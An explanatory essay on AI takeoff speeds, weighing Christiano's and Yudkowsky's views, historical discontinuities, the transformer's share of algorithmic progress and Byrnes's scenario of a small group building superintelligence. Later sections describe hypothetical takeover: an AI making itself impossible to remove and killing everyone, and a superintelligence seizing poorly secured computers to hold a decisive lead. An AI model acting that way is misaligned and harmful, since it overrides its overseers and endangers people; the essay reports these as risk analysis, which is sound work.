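The finding conflicts with AI Impacts' results less than it seems. Suppose a technology stands still for five years and then makes five years of progress overnight. Sood and Tellis would see a plateau and a jump, but AI Impacts would record no discontinuity, because the technology is exactly where the earlier trend predicted. Sood and Tellis also followed individual technologies. If several compete in one market and improve at different times, the best performance available may rise more steadily than the performance of any one technology.

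*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) presents a model in which each technology alternates between waits and steps. Fitted to 25 technologies in six markets, the model made better predictions than smooth alternatives such as Moore's law. As the number of competing technologies grew, each one improved in smaller steps, as the crowded-field argument would predict. But the waits also became longer, which the argument does not explain. A possible reason is that competing technologies divide a limited supply of money and researchers.

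Lumpiness also appears to persist under the model. Technologies with long past waits between improvements continued to improve in large steps, while those with many earlier steps tended to have smaller steps and shorter waits. A technology's own history may therefore predict its progress better than an average over all technologies, as long as the same technology remains in use.

### What counts as the field

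The critic of Christiano discussed earlier pointed out that a field's size depends on where one draws its boundary. Suppose a small group discovers a new method, "Technology X", and uses it to build transformative AI after a large jump. Someone could still defend the crowded-field argument by saying that AI was crowded but Technology X was not. If defenders can redraw the boundary after a jump, no jump could count as evidence against the argument.

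Christiano's reply defines a field by its goal instead of its method. He would be surprised if an uncrowded technology suddenly overtook the state of the art on a task that people care a lot about, even one as broad as making money. A jump from Technology X would therefore be evidence against his claim. This makes the claim testable but harder to support with the law of large numbers. Thousands of improvements to existing methods may average out to smooth progress without providing any evidence about a method that almost nobody is working on. He has to rely more on the claim that people notice a promising method and invest in it before it takes the lead.

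It is also unclear whether crowding makes progress smooth or smooth progress causes crowding. Sood and colleagues mention that firms may enter a market because they think its products are easy to improve. In that case, crowded fields would progress in many small steps even if crowding had no effect on the steps.

Under either explanation, a forecaster can use crowding as a sign of smooth progress in ordinary fields. The explanations have different implications when something other than steady success draws people to a field. Christiano begins with the value of the goal, and a sufficiently valuable goal will attract researchers whether or not there are many small improvements to find. Having more researchers still makes it more likely that someone has already taken the easy gains. But a crowd drawn by the value of the goal is weaker evidence that the remaining gains are small than a crowd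 drawn by steady success.

### Bridges, ships and algorithms

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questioned whether the historical evidence is relevant. In a written conversation about takeoff, he imagined an algorithm, quite unlike current methods, that could reason about science as well as a human with little computing power. Bensinger saw no reason to expect progress in bridge lengths or ship sizes to be more sudden in a universe where such an algorithm exists than in one where it doesn't.

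Yudkowsky agreed strongly. He compared using such trends to measuring how high various species flew in early human prehistory to work out whether one would ever leave the atmosphere. He argued that human intelligence appeared in one species and was not part of a trend across the rest of nature.

Bensinger had suggested a possible connection, that some worlds might be easier to understand and exploit than others and so have more enormous breakthroughs of every kind. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, endorsed this idea, though more weakly than he thought Christiano would. He added that past technologies also show how competitive innovation is. Ajeya Cotra, another researcher, thought the comparison needed only one similarity between bridges and AI, that people try hard to improve both. AI Impacts' evidence then shows how often people trying hard to improve a technology find an innovation far better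 than what came before.

Carl Shulman, who largely shares Christiano's view, argued from the law of large numbers. He said the law has been a good first approximation for progress in fields with thousands or millions of contributors, including computer science, because that progress was not too concentrated in a few ideas. He already expects AI to speed up AI research enormously, so he would consider it a "separate, additional miracle" if an algorithm with no weaker predecessors arrived at the same moment.

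The length of bridges has no effect on which algorithms exist, as Bensinger says, but it can still be evidence about them. If someone draws balls from an urn with an unknown mixture of colours, the first 38 balls do not change the colour of the next, but they help predict it. Past technologies can similarly inform a forecaster who doesn't know how often research turns up something far better than existing methods. Bensinger's two universes differ only in the one algorithm, so comparing them leaves out this uncertainty.

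The urn is useful only if AI comes from the same mixture as the other technologies, and more specific evidence should count for more than an average over technologies such as pyramids and telegraph cables. Bensinger made this point too, and thought the abilities of humans and of the language model GPT-3 were far better evidence. Shulman also used specific evidence but drew the opposite conclusion. AI systems had passed human performance in one domain after another over decades, while using much less computation than a human brain, which suggested to him a smoother path than human evolution took. They therefore disagree mostly about how to interpret the evidence from AI and human evolution. Historical trends provide a starting estimate, and either side could argue for moving away from that estimate.

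### Is AI a special case?

AI Impacts has reviewed several arguments that AI is more likely to jump than other technologies. One is based on evolution. Humans are vastly more successful than their closest relatives, although little evolutionary time separates them, so perhaps a small improvement near the human level brings an enormous gain in ability. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for abilities such as science and engineering, at which humans excel. A process that selected for those abilities from the start might have produced chimpanzee-sized brains that were only somewhat less capable of them than human brains are. Human success may also come more from sharing knowledge through language than from individual intelligence.

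A related argument, based on brain size, is that adding hardware to an AI system could make it disproportionately more capable. But if hardware were such a cheap way to improve performance, developers would probably be using huge amounts of it already. A jump would require the opportunity to appear suddenly, for example if someone found a new algorithm that made much better use of the same hardware.

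Such an algorithm might exist if intelligence is simple. If a technology takes only a few insights, each must contribute a large share of the progress. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* assumes that the remaining breakthroughs are all roughly the same size. If three remain, the last supplies a third of the remaining progress, and if 100 remain, it supplies 1%. The project has no settled definition of a breakthrough, so it can offer only rough categories. Its "few" category also includes the possibility that no breakthroughs remain and current methods need only minor improvements and somewhat more computation, in which case there is no final insight left to cause a jump.

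AI Impacts answers the argument from simplicity by noting that people have invented many simple things, but large discontinuities are rare. Anyone making the argument therefore needs to show both that intelligence is unusually simple and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

Software is easy to copy, so the first human-level AI could become millions of human-level AIs very quickly. Other software can spread this way too. A new audio player can reach millions of computers, but most of them already have one that is only slightly worse. AI Impacts concludes that copying could amplify a jump but not create one.

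Uneven abilities are a more difficult case. A self-driving car has to be good enough at every part of driving before people let it replace a human driver. By then it may be far better than any human at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve abruptly when such cars become common. The same might happen when AI first matches humans across a wide range of work. AI Impacts replies that one process often replaces another without a large discontinuity. People also combine human and machine abilities before full replacement, as drivers do with satellite navigation. But it concedes that some abilities are hard to combine, such as a computer's speed and a human's ability to drive safely.

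AI Impacts found none of the arguments convincing, but considered the question open. Several of its replies depend on large discontinuities being rare, and it wrote them before finishing its historical study. Grace later concluded that discontinuities, including large ones, were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. The replies remain reasonable, but they are weaker than when AI Impacts described the base rate as extremely low.

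### Continuity as a planning assumption

The dispute has practical consequences for AI developers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from AI that matches or exceeds the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. One of its background assumptions is "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps as long as inputs, such as computation and research effort, increase fairly gradually.

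They justify assuming approximate continuity partly by observing that AI progress does not appear discontinuous enough to break the assumption. They also say their approach needs it, because if AI went in one step from current chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, developers would very likely have missed some major problem. If progress is approximately continuous, they can test their safety methods on each new generation of systems and find mistaken assumptions before the stakes become much higher. They can also concentrate on abilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale, and leave more powerful systems for later.

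This kind of continuity differs from AI Impacts' measure, which compares performance with its past trend over time. If a government suddenly spent a hundred times as much on AI and performance jumped as a result, AI Impacts might record a large discontinuity. The jump would not contradict Shah and colleagues, because inputs would have jumped too. A similar surge in spending may partly explain why nuclear weapons arrived so suddenly.

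Shah and colleagues place no limit on how fast AI improves in calendar time. They find it plausible that AI will automate research and development and set off a runaway feedback loop, which would leave people very little time to notice problems and react. Suppose an increase in scale that now takes a year eventually takes a week. Approximate continuity could hold at every step, but developers would have only a week to run safety tests they once had a year to run. Shah and colleagues therefore expect that AI may have to take over more of the safety work itself.

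## How a new technology overtakes an old one

Christiano's argument from crowded fields has to account for what happens when someone finds a promising method that almost nobody is working on. He and his critic came to partly agree about this. The critic distinguished "qualitatively new ideas" from incremental improvements to existing technology, while accepting that real cases lie on a spectrum. New ideas are much harder to predict. But turning an idea into something useful takes a lot of detailed work, so the critic guessed that the first version would often be only slightly better than the state of the art, and that progress would then show a kink (a sudden change in its rate) instead of a jump.

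Christiano thinks the first version of a new technology is usually worse than the existing technology, but improves faster and eventually takes the lead. His examples include solar power, digital computers, early cars and deep learning. On this view, a forecaster can follow the continuous performance curves of both technologies and estimate when they will cross.

### The crossing

Suppose an established technology scores 100 on some measure and improves by 20% a year, while a new one scores 5 and improves by 150% a year. After *t* years their scores are 100 × 1.2^*t* and 5 × 2.5^*t*. These are equal when (2.5/1.2)^*t* = 20, which gives *t* = ln 20 / ln(2.5/1.2), or about 4.1 years.

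| Year | Established technology | Newcomer | State of the art |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5 | 100 |
| 1 | 120 | 13 | 120 |
| 2 | 144 | 31 | 144 |
| 3 | 173 | 78 | 173 |
| 4 | 207 | 195 | 207 |
| 5 | 249 | 488 | 488 |
| 6 | 299 | 1,221 | 1,221 |

The state of the art never jumps, but its growth rate rises from 20% to 150% a year the moment the new technology overtakes the old one, at a score of about 210. Nobody could predict this change from the state of the art alone, but someone who also tracked the new technology could predict it years ahead.

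Sparse records can make the kink look like a jump. In the yearly figures, the state of the art reaches 488 in year 5, while the old trend would have given 249. By AI Impacts' measure, that is a discontinuity of 3.7 years. If the first record after the crossing came two and a half years later, it would show a discontinuity of ten years, even though there was no sudden jump. This may explain some of the cases where Grace found a jump and a change of pace together. It can't explain nuclear weapons, which were thousands of times more powerful than TNT from the start.

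Christiano accepts that some technologies are far better than their predecessors as soon as they are possible, but he thinks this is rare. It could happen if a technology had a fixed cost equal to a significant share of the economy, and nobody could make a version that was cheaper to build but cost more to run.

Another commenter suggested that new algorithms often produce sudden gains. For example, simple ways of sorting a list take time proportional to the square of its length, while better methods take time that grows only slightly faster than the length. Christiano guessed that big jumps supply about 10% of progress on algorithmic problems that people care about, measured on a logarithmic scale. The commenter looked up the history of sorting and mostly conceded. They agreed that performance is more continuous than ideas, because turning an idea into performance takes money and work. The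 exception is the very beginning, when researchers often reach a fairly good algorithm quickly. The commenter still wondered whether transformative AI depends on an idea of that kind.

### How much warning people get

If people start paying attention when the newcomer reaches a fraction *f* of the established technology's performance, the time left before the crossing is:

ln(1/*f*) / ln((1 + *g*ₙ)/(1 + *g*ₑ))

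Here *g*ₙ is the newcomer's yearly growth rate and *g*ₑ is the established technology's. In the example, people who notice the newcomer when it has a tenth of the established technology's performance have 3.1 years before it overtakes, and people who notice it at half have 11 months. If the newcomer improved tenfold a year instead, people who noticed it at a tenth would have only 13 months.

Christiano thinks that in a small field, nobody pays attention to a new technology until it overtakes the old one, while in a large field, people usually start investing in it well before then and spend a significant fraction of what the old technology receives. Another participant in the thread expected that observers who extrapolated both curves would see at least three years in advance which technology would reach transformative AI.

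To have three years of warning in the example, people would have to take the newcomer seriously when it performs only 11% as well as the established technology. Many methods that perform this badly never catch up, so observers need a reliable estimate of the newcomer's growth rate as well as its current performance.

Early attention lets people see what is coming, but it also gives them less time to prepare, because the new technology overtakes the old one sooner. Suppose investors notice the new technology in year 2, and their money raises its growth from 150% to 300% a year. It then takes another 1.3 years to overtake the old one, instead of 2.1.

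A commenter in another discussion thought that a slow start makes a fast takeoff more likely. They reasoned that a new technology attracts few resources while it is worse than the old one, which leaves more room for rapid improvement once people switch. Christiano had said that cars replaced horses slowly, with many bad cars before the usable ones. The commenter replied that the bad cars got little attention and had almost no effect on horses until cars became good enough, so someone with money invested in horses would still have been surprised.

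The critic accepted that people would notice a new AI technology as it developed from an idea into a product, but thought this helped much less with forecasts for the next decade than for the next year. A technology that will matter next year probably exists already, while one that will matter in ten years may not. In the example, extrapolating the state of the art from year 0 gives exactly right forecasts for four years, but by year 10 the forecast is too low by a factor of 77. Christiano's model can therefore be correct about every crossing and still be of little use for long-range forecasts, unless the forecaster also knows how often new technologies appear and how quickly they improve.

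### Maturity and danger

The critic suggested treating progress as a function of a technology's maturity as well as time. A technology starts as a theoretical idea, becomes a proof of concept, then beats the state of the art in the laboratory, and finally becomes a commercial product. It can overtake its rivals in the laboratory long before it overtakes them in the market. In the thread, which predates ChatGPT, Christiano called deep learning useless for nearly all tasks but expected it to overtake the alternatives fairly soon. The critic replied that deep learning had perhaps already overtaken them in the laboratory.

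This matters because AI might become dangerous before it is commercially mature. Companies do a lot of work on user interfaces and on making a product work with other software, and a dangerous AI may need neither. They also have to make the system do what its users want, and an AI that doesn't do this could exist earlier. Regulation may delay sales further without delaying the danger. The critic also mentioned that the gap could be longer because the first superintelligent program might run extremely slowly and take a lot of work to speed up.

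Another participant objected that any AI intelligent enough to be dangerous could also earn billions of dollars, so the same forces should shape it as shape other valuable technologies. This is a good reason to expect heavy investment in its predecessors, but an AI that could earn billions may not have earned anything yet. If the critic is right about the order of events, laboratory results would give an earlier warning than sales.

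### When the early work is private

When developers keep a new technology secret, outsiders can see a sudden jump where the developers saw only a change in the rate of progress. Christiano thinks this is now the main reason some new technologies seem to come from nowhere. Developers on a large private project might put in 20 person-years of work before announcing anything. In the example, if the newcomer's developers kept it secret until year 6, the public state of the art would go from 299 to 1,221 in a day, which is 7.7 years of progress at the old rate. Christiano thought that even surprises of this kind were quickly becoming rarer.

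AI companies have methods that their rivals lack. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that methods specific to one company and methods shared across the industry contributed about equally to reducing the model size needed to reach a given benchmark score. At the frontier, however, scale mattered most. Between LLaMA-2-70B and GPT-4.5, scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, rose by 54.4 percentage points, and scaling accounted for more than the whole increase. Secrecy is less likely to conceal progress from scaling, because a company can hide an algorithm more easily than the data centres it needs for a much larger model.

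### The Wright brothers

Yudkowsky rejects the idea that important inventions have to grow out of a visible trend. In one of the written conversations about takeoff, he said of the Wright brothers' aeroplane: "It flew. Previous stuff didn't fly. It happens." He doubts that people at the time could have used a long story about travel or industry to predict the flight, though anyone can fit it into one with hindsight. He thinks of the arrival of general AI in the same way.

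Cotra replied on Christiano's behalf that the first flight did not immediately change travel. Many people were trying to reduce the cost per mile travelled, and it did not suddenly fall. Hardly anyone was trying to increase the height flown. Aircraft had a large effect only after decades of investment. On her account of Christiano's view, the equivalent of the first flight has already happened in AI, perhaps with the neural network AlexNet in 2012, and the world is now in the equivalent of the decades that followed. Yudkowsky thinks AI's equivalent of the first flight is still to come.

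Bensinger added that the quality of a first prototype depends on the technology's physical properties, so the first general AI doesn't have to be as weak as the first aeroplane.

Aviation also shows a limit of the crossover model. The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, was one of the large jumps that AI Impacts found. Aeroplanes had been improving in public for 16 years, but they had no transatlantic speed to measure until they could fly the whole way. People can have years of warning and still see a jump if the measure has a threshold. Cotra's reply therefore works well for cost per mile, but less well for tasks that have no effect until an AI can complete them.

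### Neural networks and the transformer

AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, is an obvious test of the model. Neural networks were decades old by then but had not been the leading method for recognising images. AlexNet's developers trained it on graphics processors, chips designed for video games that carry out many simple calculations at once. AI Impacts' short record of the contest shows no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The computation needed to match AlexNet then fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. That fits a new technology improving quickly, but without a comparable figure from before 2012 it does not show that progress sped up.

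Often nobody tracks a new technology's performance while it is still worse than the old one. Christiano predicted how he and Yudkowsky would argue about AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo. He would say it was on trend if one extended the performance of neural networks backwards, and Yudkowsky would object that nobody had measured that trend at the time. Christiano would answer that neural networks had been worse than traditional Go programs until about two years before, and that there was too little to gain from Go to justify a large effort. This defence is plausible for a board game, but it would be much less convincing if an unmeasured technology took the lead on a task worth billions.

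The transformer, a design for neural networks introduced in 2017, is a harder case for Christiano. He had said he would be surprised if a clever innovation helped more than spending four times as much on computation. When Yudkowsky asked about the transformer, Christiano used the translation results in the original paper to estimate a gain of about 100-fold for English to German and 10-fold for English to French. He agreed that both exceeded his fourfold limit. But he expected such gains to shrink as a field becomes more crowded, and guessed that the largest was already below 10-fold in machine translation and would be below 2-fold for transformative tasks.

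Yudkowsky expected more gains as large as the transformer's. He also asked whether an innovation would count if it was only slightly better than existing methods when first demonstrated but became four or ten times as efficient within a couple of years. The crossover model predicts this pattern, so Christiano's limit on sudden gains has to be tested separately from the model.

### A few large innovations or many small ones

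Researchers have since tried to measure how much of the progress in language models came from the transformer. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compared 103 transformers with 127 other models and estimated that the transformer reduced the computation needed about sevenfold. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 20% of all algorithmic gains over nine years, or nearly two years of progress. If so, the transformer made a large contribution to a mostly gradual process.

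Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate a much higher share in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models with and without particular innovations. Most innovations saved less than half the computation, and many saved much less. Together, the changes they tested made a small model only 7.9 times as efficient, while an earlier estimate put the gain from all algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold.

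Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with LSTMs, the leading type of language model before 2017, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. They extended these curves to the amounts of computation used in 2023 and calculated a total gain of 3,360-fold.

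| Source of the gain | Efficiency gain | Share of total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Change from LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Other innovations counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress is "more punctuated" than smooth exponential trends suggest. However, a single invention can produce years of smooth progress if its advantage grows with scale. Developers have increased computation about fourfold a year, and each increase widens the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. A series of more efficient modern transformers therefore gains about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs. The same series shows no progress when compared with ordinary transformers, because its advantage over them stays at twofold.

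A new method is also harder to notice when its advantage depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method might even reduce performance in small experiments and improve it in large ones. Suppose a method needs three times as much computation as its rival at first, but its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in scale. It would match its rival after a 38-fold increase, which takes about 2.6 years if computation grows 4.1-fold a year. A researcher would probably discard the method after testing it at one small size, but could predict the crossover by testing it at several. Christiano's warning therefore depends on someone running those tests.

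The 72% figure is uncertain. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* notes that it requires extending the results across about five orders of magnitude of computation, and that the relationship with scale could change over that range. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the curves by 25% in either direction, the two largest sources still supplied most of the gain. Little independent evidence is available to settle the matter. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from published models, had too little data to test whether algorithmic gains depend on scale.

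Neither estimate of the transformer's share fully accounts for training data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data explains most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. Epoch AI finds this partly persuasive. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart and their algorithms are not very different, yet a tenfold improvement every year would make the later model about a million times as efficient. Developers improve data through many separate efforts, such as filtering web pages and paying experts to write examples. If this is the main source of progress, the law of large numbers gives a better reason to expect smoothness. Millidge thinks such work is unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence, but he sees some evidence that algorithms have begun to contribute more.

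Small improvements can also arrive together. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach examines "speedruns", in which people compete to train a language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. A classification made with the AI model Claude suggests that modest changes to the model's design contributed most. In a contest with a larger model, most of the improvement came from methods that people had already developed on the smaller one, and nearly all of it arrived in one step. The record jumped because somebody applied the accumulated small improvements at once.

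### Does a new idea change the slope?

In the worked example, the new technology grows much faster than the one it replaces. But a new idea may only keep an existing trend going. One participant in the thread thought this happened surprisingly often, and recalled the chip designer Jim Keller describing Moore's law as a series of separate S-shaped curves. Each technique for shrinking transistors works for a while and then stops yielding gains, so engineers have to replace it.

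Suppose each technique triples performance before it stops improving, and a new one takes over every three years. Performance then grows by an average of 44% a year as long as new techniques keep arriving. Growth would stop without them, so all long-run progress depends on new techniques, even though none of them changes the average rate. A forecaster can extrapolate this trend without knowing what the next technique will be.

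Some evidence from AI fits this pattern. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found no clear fall in the rate of progress after the transformer's release, which suggests that the transformer did not bring a one-off gain followed by a slowdown. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates in which the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. But these are averages, and the findings on scale suggest they may be steady only because spending has grown steadily. If most of the gains come from using more computation with the same few ideas, a pause in spending growth would slow algorithmic progress too. A speed-up since 2024 could be a kink of the kind the critic described, although this depends on the choice of measure.

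Yudkowsky expects trends that span several technologies to hold most of the time, with occasional upward breaks when someone invents an algorithm as important as the transformer. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* similarly distinguishes existing systems that move up their improvement curves from new systems that start on much steeper ones. If a long exponential trend has already survived several changes of technology, that is evidence that it will survive the next one. The evidence is weaker when a single design produced most of the trend, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest of recent language models, because forecasters have then seen very few designs replaced.

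## Whether a small group could build transformative AI after a jump

The next design to replace an old one may come from outside the leading AI companies. Christiano's critic imagined a small group that invents "Technology X" and uses it to build transformative AI. This scenario combines three claims: a small group has the decisive idea, it builds the first transformative system, and it keeps a lead large enough to matter.

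A jump alone doesn't establish that a small group would have the key idea, build the first transformative system, and keep its lead. A large company might make the jump, the inventors might run out of money before their idea becomes a working system, or rivals might copy the system within weeks. Suppose, with invented figures, that a jump is certain, and there is a 50% chance that the idea comes from a small group, a 30% chance that such a group then builds the first transformative system, and a 30% chance that it keeps its lead after that. The chance of the whole scenario is 4.5%. Anyone who expects this scenario has to defend all three steps.

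Small groups have often had the decisive idea in AI without keeping the lead. Three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet on two graphics cards, and Google bought their company about six months after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer in 2017 and trained their largest translation model in three and a half days on eight processors. Google published the method, and five years later OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, at far greater expense.

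*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* assumes that a jump leaves one project in the lead at first, because one project presumably makes the jump before the others. That project need not be small. A few projects could also dominate without a jump if the fixed costs of building such AI are high enough to keep competitors out. Leads would be less secure if AI systems could easily exchange knowledge and improvements to their code.

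### Why a small group might succeed

Christiano's critic thought that turning an idea into a working system takes less work in software. Processors and operating systems handle most of the details, so a programmer with a better algorithm can often test it the same day, while someone with a better design for a solar panel has to manufacture it. The critic suggested that this partly explains why startups are so common in software and probably makes progress there less smooth.

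The critic's point that an AI could be dangerous before it is a finished product also favours small groups, because they would not need the staff to turn an AI into a product, sell it and support it. But this applies only to an AI that nobody controls, since a group that wanted to use its AI to gain power would still have to make it reliable and obedient. The argument therefore does more to show that a small group could cause a disaster than that it could win a race.

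The group might also have a decisive effect before it appeared in economic statistics. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has argued that the important date is the point of no return, after which people can do little to change the outcome. The critic compared two histories. In one, someone has an idea, attracts investment and owns a trillion-dollar company after a decade. In the other, someone builds an AI, the AI develops its own ideas, and after a decade its machines kill everyone. Even if the AI had made itself impossible to remove by the third year, world output that year might look normal. Slow economic growth would then not be reassuring, although the argument assumes that an AI could secure its position while its effects were still small.

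### Byrnes's argument for a cheap new method

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, sets out a detailed version of the small-group scenario in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He believes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which nobody has discovered and which large language models lack. His main evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which he regards as more or less one learning algorithm running in about 100 million similar units. The design of the whole brain has to fit in a rather small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after humans and chimpanzees separated. Yet people with this design invented farming, science and rockets, which had no obvious connection to life on the savannah. Byrnes concludes that a powerful and compact algorithm exists and that someone will eventually figure out how it works.

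Byrnes thinks language models get most of their power from imitating human text. Imitation produces impressive abilities early, but he expects those abilities to level off at roughly what people already know. In his view, a brain-like AI would have to work out nearly everything for itself. Its early versions would attract little attention because language models could already do the same things. By the time it did valuable intellectual work that language models could not do, it would have almost everything it needed to become superintelligent. He compares it to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that took very little more.

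He offers rough estimates of what this would require:

| Requirement | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| Hardware for training and running human-level AI | About one gaming graphics card |
| Training computation, compared with language models in 2022 | A thousandth |
| Time to train from scratch to adult human level | A couple of weeks |
| Research between the first impressive results and superintelligence | 0–30 person-years |
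| Time between the same two points | 0–2 years |

Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of research in two years. Investors would hardly have time to react, and the group would have little need for their money. The group would also have little reason to release a product, since its engineers could make much faster progress by improving the AI. Byrnes therefore expects superintelligence to arrive in a world much like today's, even if AI does none of the research that improves it. He contrasts this with the scenario *AI 2027*, which starts from language models and in which crossing the same gap takes millions of person-years of research.

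A method this cheap would be hard to keep exclusive. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence once the method was known. But he expects the first superintelligence itself to hold the decisive lead, whatever happens to its inventors. It could take over poorly secured computers and exploit profitable opportunities that nobody else had noticed, and each gain would help it make the next. Weaker AI systems could not use up these opportunities first, because many would be beyond their abilities. A group that kept its algorithm secret could slow down to run safety tests, but Byrnes expects secrecy to allow a delay of months at best.

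The cortex is good evidence that a powerful learning algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence that an unfinished version would be almost useless. The last two rows of the table depend on the second claim.

### Replies to Byrnes

If such a method existed, someone might already have found it. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with enormous profit potential. He gives a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin, and points out that a simple idea can be hard to find. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, has a million-dollar prize and is still unproven, but its proof could still turn out to be elegant. These examples show that valuable ideas can be missed for a long time, but they are little evidence of how good a new technology is when it first works.

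One commenter on the essay thought a better objection was that incomplete versions of the method would come first. People could combine these with language models, so the benefits would arrive more gradually. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but researchers still needed many years to get from the first language models to the current ones. The commenter expected that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with a much larger cluster would train a less efficient system that automated big parts of AI research. In that case, the method would benefit the owners of large data centres first.

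Another commenter argued from evolution, which works through small changes that each have to be useful when they arise. If the brain depends on 20 separate innovations, an AI with only some of them should already have some value, perhaps matching an unskilled worker, or an expert at enormous cost. A third commenter objected that researchers may not add the pieces in the same order as evolution did. Steam engines improved through a series of cruder working engines, but someone who copied a modern engine part by part might have nothing that ran until the last part was in place.

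Byrnes accepted that brain-like AI would work badly before it worked well, but he doubted that the unfinished versions would do anything language models could not. This answers the objection that these versions would give early warning but creates a problem for his scenario. The better language models become, the longer a rival method can go unnoticed, and the less the world will resemble today's by the time that method works.

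The commenters also disagreed with Byrnes about AlphaZero. Programs took many years to go from ordinary to exceptional human ability at Go. From published training results, the first commenter estimated that a program like AlphaZero would need about 30 to 300 times as much computation to go from a skilled human level to far beyond the best player. Whether that would delay a small group depends on how much computation the skilled level required. If one gaming card could reach that level in two weeks, the group could rent 300 cards and complete the increase in another two weeks. If it took the largest cluster in the world, and developers increased computation fourfold a year, the same increase would take two and a half to four years. Byrnes's argument therefore requires the new method to need little computation from the beginning as well as eventually.

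Byrnes's forecast also depends on language models not becoming transformative AI first. In early 2026 he told Liron, in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, that he should not have said they would "plateau", because they could keep improving in some ways without ever matching people in others. He supposed their recent abilities would have surprised him if he had been forced to predict them. He still expected them to struggle with work unlike anything in their training data.

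Liron, a software engineer, said coding agents did in half an hour what would have taken him a weekend. Byrnes had compared language models to PyTorch, a standard programming library, as tools that would help researchers find the new method without changing the nature of the research. That comparison now looks strained, but better coding agents do not show that his brain-like algorithm is impossible.

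### Money and computation

If the group needs several years to develop its method, it will probably not stay small. Once it has promising results, investors will offer it money, and larger companies will try to hire its staff or copy its work. Christiano's critic found this plausible. But the founders could remain in charge as their company grows. OpenAI and Anthropic both began with few people and went on to raise billions of dollars. Investment therefore makes it unlikely that the group will still be small when it succeeds, but does much less to reduce the chance that a few people will control the result.

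The group would need much of that money for computation. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024. Most of it paid for experiments and other research rather than the final training runs of released models. Even if the group could afford one large training run, it would have to work out what to train, and it could run far fewer experiments than its rivals to do so.

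Some inventions also help less in small experiments. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the work by Gundlach and colleagues, extends their results to the most advanced models of 2025. The tested innovations that help equally at every scale accounted for less than 10% of the total improvement. Most of the rest depended on scale, so a group confined to small training runs would have missed it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* takes this as moderate evidence that governments could not stop algorithmic progress by restricting research but not computation.

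Byrnes sees the opposite problem, that restrictions on large data centres would do little to stop a method that runs on a gaming card. In a note added in July 2026, he argues that language models have had a long series of improvements because they rely on data and computation, and that brain-like AI would not share this reliance. He discusses those improvements further in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. If he is right, the history of language models is poor evidence against his view, but it cannot support his low estimates either.

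Small groups benefit as existing abilities come to require less computation. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computation needed to reach an existing level of ability will fall about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. If the 20-fold rate continued, a group with a thousandth of the leader's computation could reach the leader's present level in about 2.3 years. It would take about ten years at 2-fold a year and about 16 months at 200-fold. The leader would have advanced by then, so this decline helps a small group match old systems more than it helps the group build the first transformative one. It also makes a lead hard to keep if rivals can learn the method.

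### Startups and averages

One participant argued to Christiano's critic that to judge from startups whether a small group can beat much larger competitors, one has to count the startups that fail as well as those that succeed. If startups as a whole returned 100% while the rest of the economy returned 5%, that would count strongly against Christiano's model. If they returned 10%, they would look like ordinary risky investments.

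Suppose 100 startups each raise $1 million, 99 of them lose everything, and one returns $110 million, or 110 times its investment. The investors earn 10% overall. An average return of 10% means each startup has at most a 1% chance of doing this well, but if 100 startups each have an independent 1% chance, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. The average matters to an investor who holds shares in all of them, but for everyone affected by transformative AI, the first success may matter far more than the 99 failures.

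The same participant also observed that a handful of people can make a video game that earns tens of millions of dollars, while a company developing self-driving cars has to spend billions on engineers and hardware. They were still sympathetic to the idea that the first transformative AI would resemble a surprise hit from a small studio. Christiano thought that startups making rapid, unpredictable progress towards a technological goal accounted for a very small share of overall progress.

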